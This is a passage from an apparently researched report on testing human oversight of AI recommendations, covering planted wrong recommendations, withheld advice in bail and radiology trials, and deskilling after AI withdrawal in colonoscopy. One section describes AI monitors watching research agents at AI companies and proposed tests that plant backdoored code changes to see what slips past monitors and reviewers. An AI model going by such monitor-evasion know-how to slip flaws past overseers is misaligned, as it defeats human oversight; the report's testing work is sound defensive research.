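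The projection scores were higher than the covert-test results, so a screener who finds 90% of projected weapons will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. One reason is that some of the projected images look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged that the software had visibly misplaced the item in 24% of the images, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe. They considered 26% unrealistic as scenarios, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images.

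When the software projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% when it used a bag or suitcase. A tester who plants cases in AI-assisted review could check for a similar pattern, since some types of file are probably much easier to fake than others.

### Planting cases in AI-assisted review

*Mandatory Review Workflow*, an anonymous online guide to complying with the AI Act, recommends calibration injection for high-risk AI systems, using the known-answer cases with which the organisation tests the AI. It says evidence supports the technique but cites no study, and it leaves most practical decisions to the reader.

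#### Choosing the cases

The best source of known-answer cases is probably closed cases in which someone later discovered that the AI had made a mistake. A benefits office, for example, might use an honest claim that the model wrongly scored as high risk and the claimant successfully appealed. The tester changes the name, address and dates and puts the claim back in the queue. The error is plausible because the AI actually made it. But closed cases over-represent the mistakes that someone can discover, because a wrongly scored claim has no settled answer if the claimant never appealed.

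A tester can take a case with a settled answer and attach an invented, wrong recommendation to it. This provides as many errors as the test needs, but they are less realistic. A real AI error usually stems from something in the case, such as an odd pattern of earnings, that could also mislead the operator. An ordinary file with an invented error contains nothing like that, so operators may reject planted errors more often than real ones.

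The planted claims should include honest ones with high scores, to test for errors of commission, and fraudulent ones with low scores, to test for errors of omission. If an office sends reviewers only high-scoring claims, they would recognize a low-scoring one as planted, so the tester would also have to send them some real low-scoring claims.

#### Right recommendations as well as wrong ones

If every injected recommendation is wrong, an operator who recognises an injected case knows the recommendation is wrong without reading the file. Injecting some correct recommendations as well removes that shortcut, and these are needed to measure the false rejection rate directly.

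An organisation that knows its AI's error rate can also estimate the false rejection rate from its ordinary override records. Rearranging the earlier formula for the override rate gives

$$\text{false rejection rate}=\frac{\text{override rate}-e\times\text{deferral resistance}}{1-e},$$

where $e$ is again the AI's error rate. With an override rate of 8%, an error rate of 10% and a deferral resistance of 60% on the injected errors, the false rejection rate is 2.2%, the same as for operator A. The estimate is fragile, because it assumes that operators treat real errors like injected ones. If they reject only 40% of the real errors, the true figure is 4.4%, twice as high.

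#### Stopping a planted error

The test must ensure that no one loses money when an operator accepts a planted "decline". With a closed case under an invented identity, the main danger is that the decision reaches other systems, so that the office sends a letter to a real address or enters a fraud marker on a real record. The tester can keep a list of injected cases hidden from operators and block those decisions at the last step before they take effect. As a further safeguard, the invented claimant can have no working bank account or postal address, so that nothing happens even if the block fails.

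Planting a false recommendation on an open case is much riskier. A real person is waiting for the decision, so the office has to intercept the operator's answer and have someone decide again without the false recommendation. Airports do something similar when the screener examines the bag a second time, but that takes seconds. In a hospital, a false AI mark on a waiting patient's scan could delay treatment or lead to a biopsy before anyone intervened. Using an old scan under a fictitious name avoids this, as long as no colleague tries to contact the patient.

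Operators also lose time on injected cases that they could spend on real ones. If 2% of cases are injected, operators spend about 2% of their working time on them, and in an office with a backlog some claimants will wait a little longer.

#### Giving feedback

Airport screeners learn within seconds whether they caught a fake weapon projected into an X-ray image. They can learn from the feedback while the image is still in front of them, and because real threats are so rare, it may be the only feedback they ever get. In AI-assisted review, similar feedback could show the operator which document in the file contradicted the recommendation. It should also make clear that the case was fictional, so that a child-protection worker, for example, doesn't keep worrying about a family that does not exist.

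Feedback can also mislead operators. Buser and colleagues point out that an airport screener who presses the button and learns that no fictional threat was present may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Likewise, an operator who rejects a recommendation and receives no "test case" message might assume that the AI was right and change the decision back. Sending the feedback at the end of the week would prevent this, but operators would learn less from a case they had half forgotten. An organisation that only wants a measurement can wait until the test is over to send feedback.

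### Results from live AI-assisted review

The clearest published example comes from the language-learning company Duolingo, which runs an online English test that universities use for admissions. An AI model flags unusual typing patterns that suggest a candidate is copying a text instead of composing one, and human supervisors (proctors) review those parts of the video. ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026) summarises an experiment that Duolingo published as "When Machines Mislead".

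The researchers added fake AI alerts to past exam sessions in which nobody had cheated and put the sessions into the proctors' normal workflow. The proctors did not know about the experiment. Because the sessions were old, a wrong decision could not harm any candidate. The proctors accepted half of the fake alerts, so their deferral resistance was 50%.

The same proctors scored above 90% on the company's routine accuracy checks. Both results can be true. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidates copy a text, and the AI flags 400 of them along with 95 of the 9,500 honest candidates. (The 95 matches the 1% false positive rate that ZenML gives for the model, but the other figures are invented.) A proctor who accepts every right alert and half of the wrong ones decides 90% of the flagged cases correctly, but still accuses about 48 honest people. When most of the AI's advice is right, routine accuracy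 checks can easily miss that people fail to resist the wrong advice.

The fake alerts may have been easier to reject than real false alarms, where an honest candidate types strangely. But some proctors might have suspected copying even without an alert, and the 50% figure does not separate them from those the alert misled. Proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts after Duolingo told them to treat alerts as preliminary and look for independent evidence in the video. ZenML gives no matching figures for genuine alerts, so the proctors may just have become more willing to reject any alert.

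No one seems to have published results from injecting wrong recommendations into live AI-assisted review in medicine, content moderation or public administration. The mammography researchers, including Taib and colleagues, used special reading sessions, and Anthropic showed its dangerous commands to testers it had hired for a coding study. Organisations may be running such tests privately, but outsiders cannot learn from them.

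AI companies have the same gap in their own oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how these companies delegate research to AI agents. Other AI systems monitor the agents and send a few suspicious records to human reviewers. Apollo has planted failures in agents' records to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

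In one proposed test, a company would plant flaws throughout its AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. In a second, the company would give senior staff flawed proposals from AI agents, such as one to deploy a new model, and count how many they override. The second count measures deferral resistance, but staff could score perfectly by rejecting every proposal, so the test would also need some sound ones.

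The company would learn little about its human reviewers by planting flaws throughout the agents' work, because few of the flaws would reach them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people read about 50 of them. If the filters passed on flagged records at random, a flagged flaw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filters presumably do better than that, but it would still help to plant some flaws directly in the reviewers' queue. Even then, if 2% of the 50 weekly records were planted, the whole team would see one planted flaw a week and take almost two years to see 100.

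### Problems with hidden tests

#### Whether to tell the staff

People who know about a test may work more carefully than usual. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues say that tests with planted flaws plausibly overstate how well people detect flaws in real work. ThinkTech considers blind checks more reliable than announced ones but harder to carry out. A completely secret test works properly only until the first operator finds out, and staff who discover that their employer gave them false information may reasonably stop trusting both the employer and the AI.

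The airport used a compromise in which screeners knew that projected weapons would appear but not when. Knowing this makes people more careful, but if the programme is permanent, so is the extra care, and the score describes how they really work under it. The score no longer applies if the organisation ends the programme. An organisation that wants to know how operators behaved before any testing began has to run a first round in secret, as Duolingo did, and then tell them.

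The airport's covert tests with real objects, which resemble the "mystery shopping" some auditors use, provide a check on the projection scores. Buser and colleagues advise keeping these tests, partly because they also cover bag searches and pat-downs.

#### Errors that rarely occur

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Buser reports this effect from earlier research and from her own laboratory experiment with screeners. In AI-assisted review, the target is a wrong recommendation, so as an AI improves, its remaining errors may become harder to catch. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment with recruiters in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua explored a similar worry, that people stop deliberating when an AI seems too good.

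Injection makes errors more common, which changes the conditions the test is supposed to measure. If an AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the tester makes 2% of all cases injected errors, operators see about five times as many wrong recommendations as before, which may raise their deferral resistance. This is one of the method's main attractions for airports, because seeing weapons more often keeps screeners alert. But the tester's result probably overstates how well the same office would do without injection. The tester could estimate the size of the effect by randomly assigning teams different injection rates, such as 0.5% and 4%, and comparing their scores.

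The effect can also distort d′. Research on X-ray screening attributes it mainly to a change in people's threshold for reporting a target, not in their ability to see one. The usual formula for d′ would be unaffected by this if the evidence from harmless bags and dangerous bags varied equally, but several studies that Buser cites suggest that it doesn't. She recommends a related measure, $d_a$, which allows for unequal variation:

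$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\left[z(\text{hit rate})-s\,z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

For X-ray images, $s$ is about 0.6. Suppose a screener catches 80% of weapons with a false alarm rate of 10%. When weapons become rarer, the screener demands more evidence before reporting one, so the detection rate falls to 65% and the false alarm rate to 2%. Ordinary d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.4, as if the screener had improved, while $d_a$ stays at about 2.0. Nobody seems to have established the right value of $s$ for people who review AI recommendations, so testers should be cautious when comparing d′ across injection rates.

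#### Recognising the planted cases

Some screeners recognise projected weapons because the images look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that this could be a security problem as well as a measurement problem, since screeners might start looking for the software's mistakes instead of weapons. An operator could similarly learn that claims with no previous correspondence are usually tests, read those carefully and click through the rest.

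Repetition makes test cases easier to recognize. The airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener who worked there for all four years would have seen about 2,800 projected threats, or each item around five times. Claims and medical histories are probably easier to remember than knives, and colleagues talk about the strange ones. So an operator should never see the same case twice, and a case that several operators have seen should soon be retired.

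A tester can also check the disguise by giving some operators a list of recent cases after a round of testing and asking them to pick out the injected ones. If they do no better than chance, the disguise has probably worked. If they succeed, the tester should discard the scores from the cases they recognised and find out what gave those cases away.

#### Fairness to staff

Scores based on a few injected cases can be unfair to individuals. Suppose an office requires retraining for anyone who rejects fewer than half of 20 injected errors. An operator whose true rejection rate is 60% has about a 13% chance of failing by chance, and if the office repeats the test every quarter, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 42%. With 100 injected errors in a single test, the operator's chance of failing drops below 2%.

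Even large-scale airport screening does not always produce enough data. In the last half-year that Buser and colleagues studied, more than half of the screeners had seen too few projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, and none had seen enough for 0.9. Pistillo and colleagues mention clinical laboratories as another precedent. These must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, and the laboratory itself faces sanctions.

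That seems the better model for AI-assisted review. The organisation chose the AI, the targets and the time allowed for each case, so a low team score is more likely to reflect those choices than a shortage of conscientious people. It could tell operators in advance that testing takes place, publish the team's result and keep individual scores for private feedback. Before acting on a low individual score, it should give the operator a longer second test and let them explain their decisions, because someone who accepted a planted error may have had only four minutes to read a file that needs ten.

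## Trials that withhold the recommendation case by case

A withholding test hides some of the recommendations in an operator's usual cases, whereas calibration injection adds invented cases. Two large trials have used this method, one in a Wisconsin court and one among radiologists reading past X-rays. The recommendations did not make decisions more accurate on average in either trial, though the likely reasons are quite different.

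### Randomising cases, operators or periods

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call a tool "silently deployed" in cases where it records a recommendation without showing it. Researchers must choose these cases at random. If supervisors hid the risk score only for easy claims, for example, reviewers would seem to do well without it.

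A tester can also randomise operators or periods of time instead of cases.

| What chance assigns | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Each claim has a 50% chance of showing its score | Each reviewer works both ways, so differences between reviewers cancel out | Habits from the shown cases can affect decisions in the hidden ones |
| Operators | Half of the reviewers see every score and half see none | Reviewers without the AI pick up no habits from it | Needs many reviewers, because some are stricter than others |
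| Periods | The whole office sees scores in some weeks and not in others | Easy to run where colleagues discuss cases | The mix of claims changes from week to week, and habits can outlast a period |

A trial that randomises operators needs many of them to give a precise estimate. Suppose an office has 20 reviewers, and the share of their decisions that match the AI's varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A comparison of ten reviewers with the AI and ten without it has a 95% interval of almost 9 points either side, however many claims each person handles. Randomising cases avoids this problem because it compares the same reviewer's decisions with and without the AI's recommendation.

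### A judge with and without a risk score

Shortly after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a first hearing and decides how the arrested person can go free until the case ends. The judge can require a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before being released.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to help with this decision. It uses a person's age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail, and the judge may ignore the recommendation.

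*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to randomize whether the judge saw the PSA. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them but gave the judge a printout only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group. The assignment ran for 30 months, from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

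The first analysis covers 1,891 people.

| Judge's decision | PSA shown | PSA hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.4%) | 705 (74.8%) |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 130 (13.7%) | 132 (14.0%) |
| Larger cash bail | 113 (11.9%) | 106 (11.2%) |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared each decision with the recommendation for that case, using a slightly updated version of the same data, and found an influence that does not appear in these totals. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was shown (95% interval roughly 2 to 10 points). The PSA must have moved some decisions towards cash bail and others towards a signature bond, and these changes cancelled out in the totals. A tester who records only how many claims an office approves, with and without the AI, could miss the AI's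 influence in the same way.

The recommendation still had only a small effect on the judge's decisions. The judge went against it in just over 30% of cases, usually with a more lenient decision. The cases in which the judge did not see the PSA show that nearly all of the judge's agreement with it would have happened anyway.

In January 2024, the Harvard research group that ran the trial summarised its final results for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Decisions again shifted modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. The changes had no measurable benefit. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial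 fairness did not differ significantly.

The trial may provide little evidence about other judges. The research papers describe only one judge, although the 2024 summary refers to "Commissioners". According to the summary, the prosecution and defence lawyers also received the PSA whenever the judge did, so the 5.6 points may include some influence from lawyers who built their arguments around the score.

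### How to judge decisions without knowing every outcome

To find out whether the PSA made decisions more accurate, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. If the judge imposes cash bail, they can't observe what the person would have done on a signature bond, so they can't count the unnecessary bail decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in that number without knowing the number itself. Chance formed the two groups, so the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both. Each of these people received either a signature bond, in which case their good behaviour is on record, or unnecessary cash bail. If the first outcome is one point more common in the group with the PSA, the second must be one point less common:

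$$\text{change in unnecessary bail}=-\,\text{change in signature bonds followed by no new crime}.$$

In Imai and colleagues' data, for example, 503 of 948 people (53.1%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime with the PSA, compared with 494 of 943 (52.4%) without it. Unnecessary bail was therefore about 0.7 points less common with the PSA. The opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by a new crime, can be observed directly, and it fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the judge's two kinds of mistake fell by just under two points. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5.5, so the data are compatible with a useful improvement, no effect or some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cases and also found no significant change in accuracy. When they looked only at cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail,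 they found no clear sign that the judge was overriding the right ones.

The method assumes that the PSA can affect an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If a judge or defence lawyer told the arrested person that the score marked them as dangerous, and this changed how they behaved, the subtraction would no longer be exact.

#### The algorithm on its own

Judges made every decision in the trial, but the stored recommendations show what each decision would have been under the PSA alone. When the judge and the PSA agree, they are equally right or wrong, so the comparison depends on the two kinds of cases where they disagree.

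If the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the person's later behaviour shows which of them was right. This can't be known when the judge imposed cash bail against a PSA recommendation of a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the result twice, once as if the PSA had been right in every such case and once as if it had been wrong in every one, and the true result lies between the two. This range was narrow enough to be useful in Dane County because the PSA was usually harsher than the judge, so most disagreements were of the first kind.

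Even allowing for this range, the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge. For the opposite mistake, a release followed by a new crime, the differences were generally not significant. Whether the judge or the PSA is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. The data favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. With a lower ratio the answer is unclear, and the data did not favour the PSA at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

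These results come from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Imposing bail counts as correct if the person would have offended without it, whether or not bail prevented the offence. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would have deterred only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, even a judge who predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly could do little to reduce crime through bail.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

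In Dane County, the judge lost little by mostly ignoring the recommendation, because it was not very good. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested people with a much stronger AI.

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to examine chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. In a two-by-two design, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned only from X-rays, so only the radiologists could use the history. Since many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers combined the opinions of five experienced chest specialists to determine the correct answers.

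The AI matched the specialists' answers better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those probabilities, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history reduced the average distance between their estimates and the correct answer by 4%.

The average includes both gains and losses. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure. The loss is odd, because someone who uses information correctly cannot, on average, do worse by having more of it.

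To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used a standard model of how people combine two sources of evidence:

$$\log(\text{final odds})=b\,\log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence})+d\,\log(\text{own odds}).$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds that the patient has the condition. For someone who combines the two sources correctly, $b$ and $d$ are both 1. The radiologists had a $b$ of 0.26 and a $d$ of 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect".

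Suppose a radiologist considers a condition 50% likely, and independent evidence from the AI should cut the odds to one ninth of their value. The probability should fall to 10%, but with a $b$ of 0.26 it falls only to 36%.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, when both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, estimates a 40% chance that the patient has the condition, and then learns that the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is above the usual 10%, it looks like further evidence for the condition, and the model predicts that the radiologist will raise the estimate to about 50%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds little and may even be a reason to go lower.

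#### When low deference is an error

A test that uses only wrong advice would probably overstate how well these radiologists use AI advice, because people who give the AI a quarter of the weight it deserves will resist many of its errors but also fail to benefit when it is right. The recommendation had a modest effect both here and in Dane County. Following the PSA more closely would probably have led to more unnecessary bail in the court, whereas most participants in the radiology study would have come closer to the specialists' answers by copying the AI.

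Giving the AI's prediction more weight would not necessarily have helped these radiologists. If they still double-counted the evidence they shared with the AI, it could have made their decisions worse in uncertain cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

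This finding has limits. The specialists who set the standard may make some of the same mistakes, although the results held under several other definitions of the correct answer. The weights are also averages, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

### Recording a first judgement before the advice

Estimating $b$ and $d$ requires knowing how the same radiologist judges the same patient with and without the AI. One way is to record the radiologist's first judgement before revealing the recommendation. In this sequential form, the radiologist still gets the advice before making a final decision.

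The second judgement always follows an earlier look at the same X-ray, so a radiologist may notice something new whether or not the AI has marked it. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by running three versions of the experiment, each with a different weakness.

| Version | Radiologists | How it worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | Each saw 60 patients once, in four blocks of 15 with different information, in random order | No patient seen both with and without the AI |
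| Washout | 33 | Each saw the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | They might remember a patient or the AI's earlier prediction |
| Sequential | 35 | Each saw 50 patients without the AI and then again with it | A second look may change the answer by itself |

The gap between sessions, called a washout period, is meant to be long enough for people to forget the cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by checking whether radiologists' unaided estimates were closer to the AI's predictions if they had seen those predictions in an earlier session, as they should have been if the radiologists remembered them. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

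Order had little effect on accuracy either, though people worked faster as they got used to the software. The three versions gave broadly similar results. This is reassuring because a second look, a fading memory and a difference between sets of patients probably wouldn't all produce the same error.

People can forget a particular X-ray during a two-week washout, but they are unlikely to lose a general habit, such as searching less carefully because the AI usually catches abnormalities.

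### What operators carry from one case to the next

Case-by-case trials normally assume that a decision depends only on whether the operator saw the recommendation in that case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, think this is unrealistic. A judge who sees scores in only half of the cases may ignore them to treat everyone consistently, or may learn which kinds of people tend to get high scores and apply that pattern when the score is hidden. Either would make the AI's influence look smaller than it would be if the judge always saw the score.

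Raji and Liu model three ways earlier cases could change how readily someone follows a recommendation. Seeing recommendations more often could make people follow them more. Seeing many "high risk" warnings could make people follow fewer of them, because they can act on only a limited number. Seeing the AI make mistakes could also make people less likely to follow its recommendations.

The first of these can produce a large error. Imagine a judge who, working alone, would depart from the algorithm in 30% of cases, always by being more lenient. The trial hides half of the recommendations. When a recommendation is shown, the judge defers to it in half of the disagreements, so the trial measures a pull of 15 percentage points. If the county then showed every recommendation, the judge might get used to them and defer in 80% of disagreements. The pull would then be 24 points, and the trial would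 have understated it. If warnings instead wear people out, the trial would overstate the influence.

Raji and Liu also applied their models to the Dane County data, using simulated judges. Changing who saw which scores altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. These simulations show how large the problem could be if people behaved as the models assume, but they are not evidence that the Dane County judge behaved that way.

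Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the sequence of earlier shown and hidden cases affected the judge's decisions, and found no evidence that it did. They also used only each person's first arrest in the study, so the judge could not remember an earlier score for the same person but could still form general habits.

Raji and Liu reply that a test based on the order of cases cannot detect the effect they have in mind. After the first few dozen cases, the judge has seen the PSA in about half of them whatever the order, so the habit has already formed and reshuffling the cases does not reveal it. This seems right, because detecting such a habit requires comparing people with different amounts of exposure, and under Dane County's design everyone had about the same amount.

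#### Trials that measure the change in habits

One solution is to randomise at two levels. The tester first randomly assigns operators to see the recommendation in, say, 10%, 50% or 90% of their cases, then randomly selects the cases. If the recommendation influences decisions equally in all three groups, carry-over is probably not a serious problem. If its influence grows with exposure, the tester can estimate what would happen if operators saw every recommendation.

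Wang and Baiocchi go further and treat the change in habits as something to measure. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had dealt with it. Suppose a tester looks at the quality of decisions in the sixth month of a trial. Wang and Baiocchi would separate these effects:

- **Immediate effect:** people who see the AI for the first time that month, compared with people who have never had it.
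- **Habituation effect:** people who have had it for all six months, compared with those seeing it for the first time.
- **Global effect:** people who have had it for all six months, compared with people who have never had it.

A fourth, the skilling effect, concerns people who lose the AI after using it, and belongs with withdrawal tests.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If first-time users make six more correct decisions per hundred than people without the AI, and long-term users make eight fewer than first-time users, the global effect is a loss of two correct decisions per hundred, even though a short trial would have shown a gain of six and supported using the tool.

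Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all of these. Some operators always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different, randomly chosen times, and some stop at different times. They show mathematically that randomising case by case gives biased estimates if people become more reliant on the AI, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. Their design avoids this bias but gives less precise estimates. They published it in July 2026, so results from real workplaces will take time.

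For now, an office with five reviewers has little choice but to randomise cases. The result will describe how those reviewers behave when they see half of the recommendations, so it may not apply to a system that shows all of them.

### Whether hiding useful advice is fair

If a recommendation helps, the people in whose cases it is withheld lose that benefit, usually without knowing about the trial. In a hospital, for example, doctors could miss a cancer.

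Dane County answered that nobody knew whether the PSA would help. The county was just introducing it, so people in the hidden group received the same kind of hearing as everyone before them. Harvard University's review board approved the experiment. Danser and colleagues found that showing the PSA neither helped nor harmed, so withholding it does not seem to have disadvantaged the hidden group.

Researchers can learn only after a trial whether withholding the recommendation did harm, and in some trials it may have. In Grimon and Mills's randomised child-protection trial, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could consult the score. The control group therefore probably included some children the score could have protected. But without a control group, nobody would have known the score was useful.

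The argument from ignorance is weaker when an AI is already in use and has good evidence behind it. A trial can then limit the extra mistakes by hiding fewer recommendations. In the earlier example, operators are right in 91% of cases with the AI and 84% without it, so in a trial of 1,000 cases, hiding half of the recommendations leads to about 35 extra mistakes, while hiding a tenth leads to about seven. Hiding only a tenth also makes the estimate less precise, widening the 95% interval for the pull of 14 points from about 10–18 to about 6–22.

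An organisation can also use the hidden recommendation as a safety check. The operator decides without seeing it, and the system records the answer. If the recommendation strongly contradicts that answer, a colleague reviews the case before the decision takes effect. The tester analyses the operator's original answer, and the patient or claimant still benefits from the AI. The reviews take some staff time, and operators might be less careful if they know that a colleague may catch their mistakes.

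Agarwal and colleagues avoided the ethical problem by using past patients' cases. Their participants knew this and might have tried less hard than they would with a patient waiting. However, they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally examined the same patients, which suggests that they did not try less hard.

A trial may also stop withholding the recommendation before the results are known. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary reporting that the PSA had made no difference to crime or court attendance appeared four years later.

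## Tests after the AI is taken away

A withdrawal test takes away an AI that people have been using and compares their work with how they did before they had it, or with the work of people who never had it. In a withholding test, operators still see the AI's recommendation in their other cases. In the best-known withdrawal study, experienced doctors found fewer growths on their own after their clinics introduced AI. A later study did not find this decline, and laboratory experiments have so far tested only a few minutes of exposure to AI.

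### Why unaided skill matters for overriding

Operators who cannot judge a case have no good grounds for rejecting a wrong recommendation about it. A benefits reviewer who has relied on risk scores for two years may have forgotten how to read a self-employed claimant's accounts, and so may not notice that a score is wrong.

A withdrawal test measures how well people judge cases without the AI, but not whether they will overrule its advice when they can see it. Suppose one reviewer would avoid 90% of the AI's errors when working alone, but accepts every AI score when it is visible. A colleague would avoid only 70% alone, but never abandons a correct judgement because of the AI's score. Although the first reviewer would do better in a withdrawal test, the second would stop far more of the AI's errors in real work.

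*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and others, in which automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. This suggests that these abilities are most at risk, and an operator needs much the same ones to recognise a bad recommendation and replace it.

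### Colonoscopies in Poland before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a randomised trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left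 out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

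Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that endoscopists learn to wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically, and cite a study in which AI support reduced how far people's eyes travelled across the image. Both explanations concern habits more than knowledge, which seems plausible because doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months, particularly when they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the AI.

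#### Different patients

The study was observational, and its two groups of patients differed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that met the study's criteria rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients in the main comparison were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men.

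Age alone cannot explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points. The change in median age suggests a much smaller shift. Men have more adenomas than women, so the larger share of men should have raised the rate. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced.

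They could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients, and people from a waiting list may differ from those doctors see promptly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The results from the days with AI also leave room for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, 2.9 percentage points more than on AI-free days but 3.1 points less than before they had the AI. If the patients were comparable throughout, the doctors did worse with the AI's help than they had done alone before it was introduced. A simpler possibility is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

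Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same figures, which is that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Doctors in the control group often use the AI on other days, and this may make them worse at working without it. Trials that withhold recommendations case by case have the same carry-over problem. Measuring doctors' performance before the AI is introduced can help to reveal it.

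#### Missing times and secondary outcomes

Margondai and colleagues list other published criticisms, including that the study did not report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. If doctors hurried because they had more diagnostic patients, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked these data.

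Critics also object that two secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

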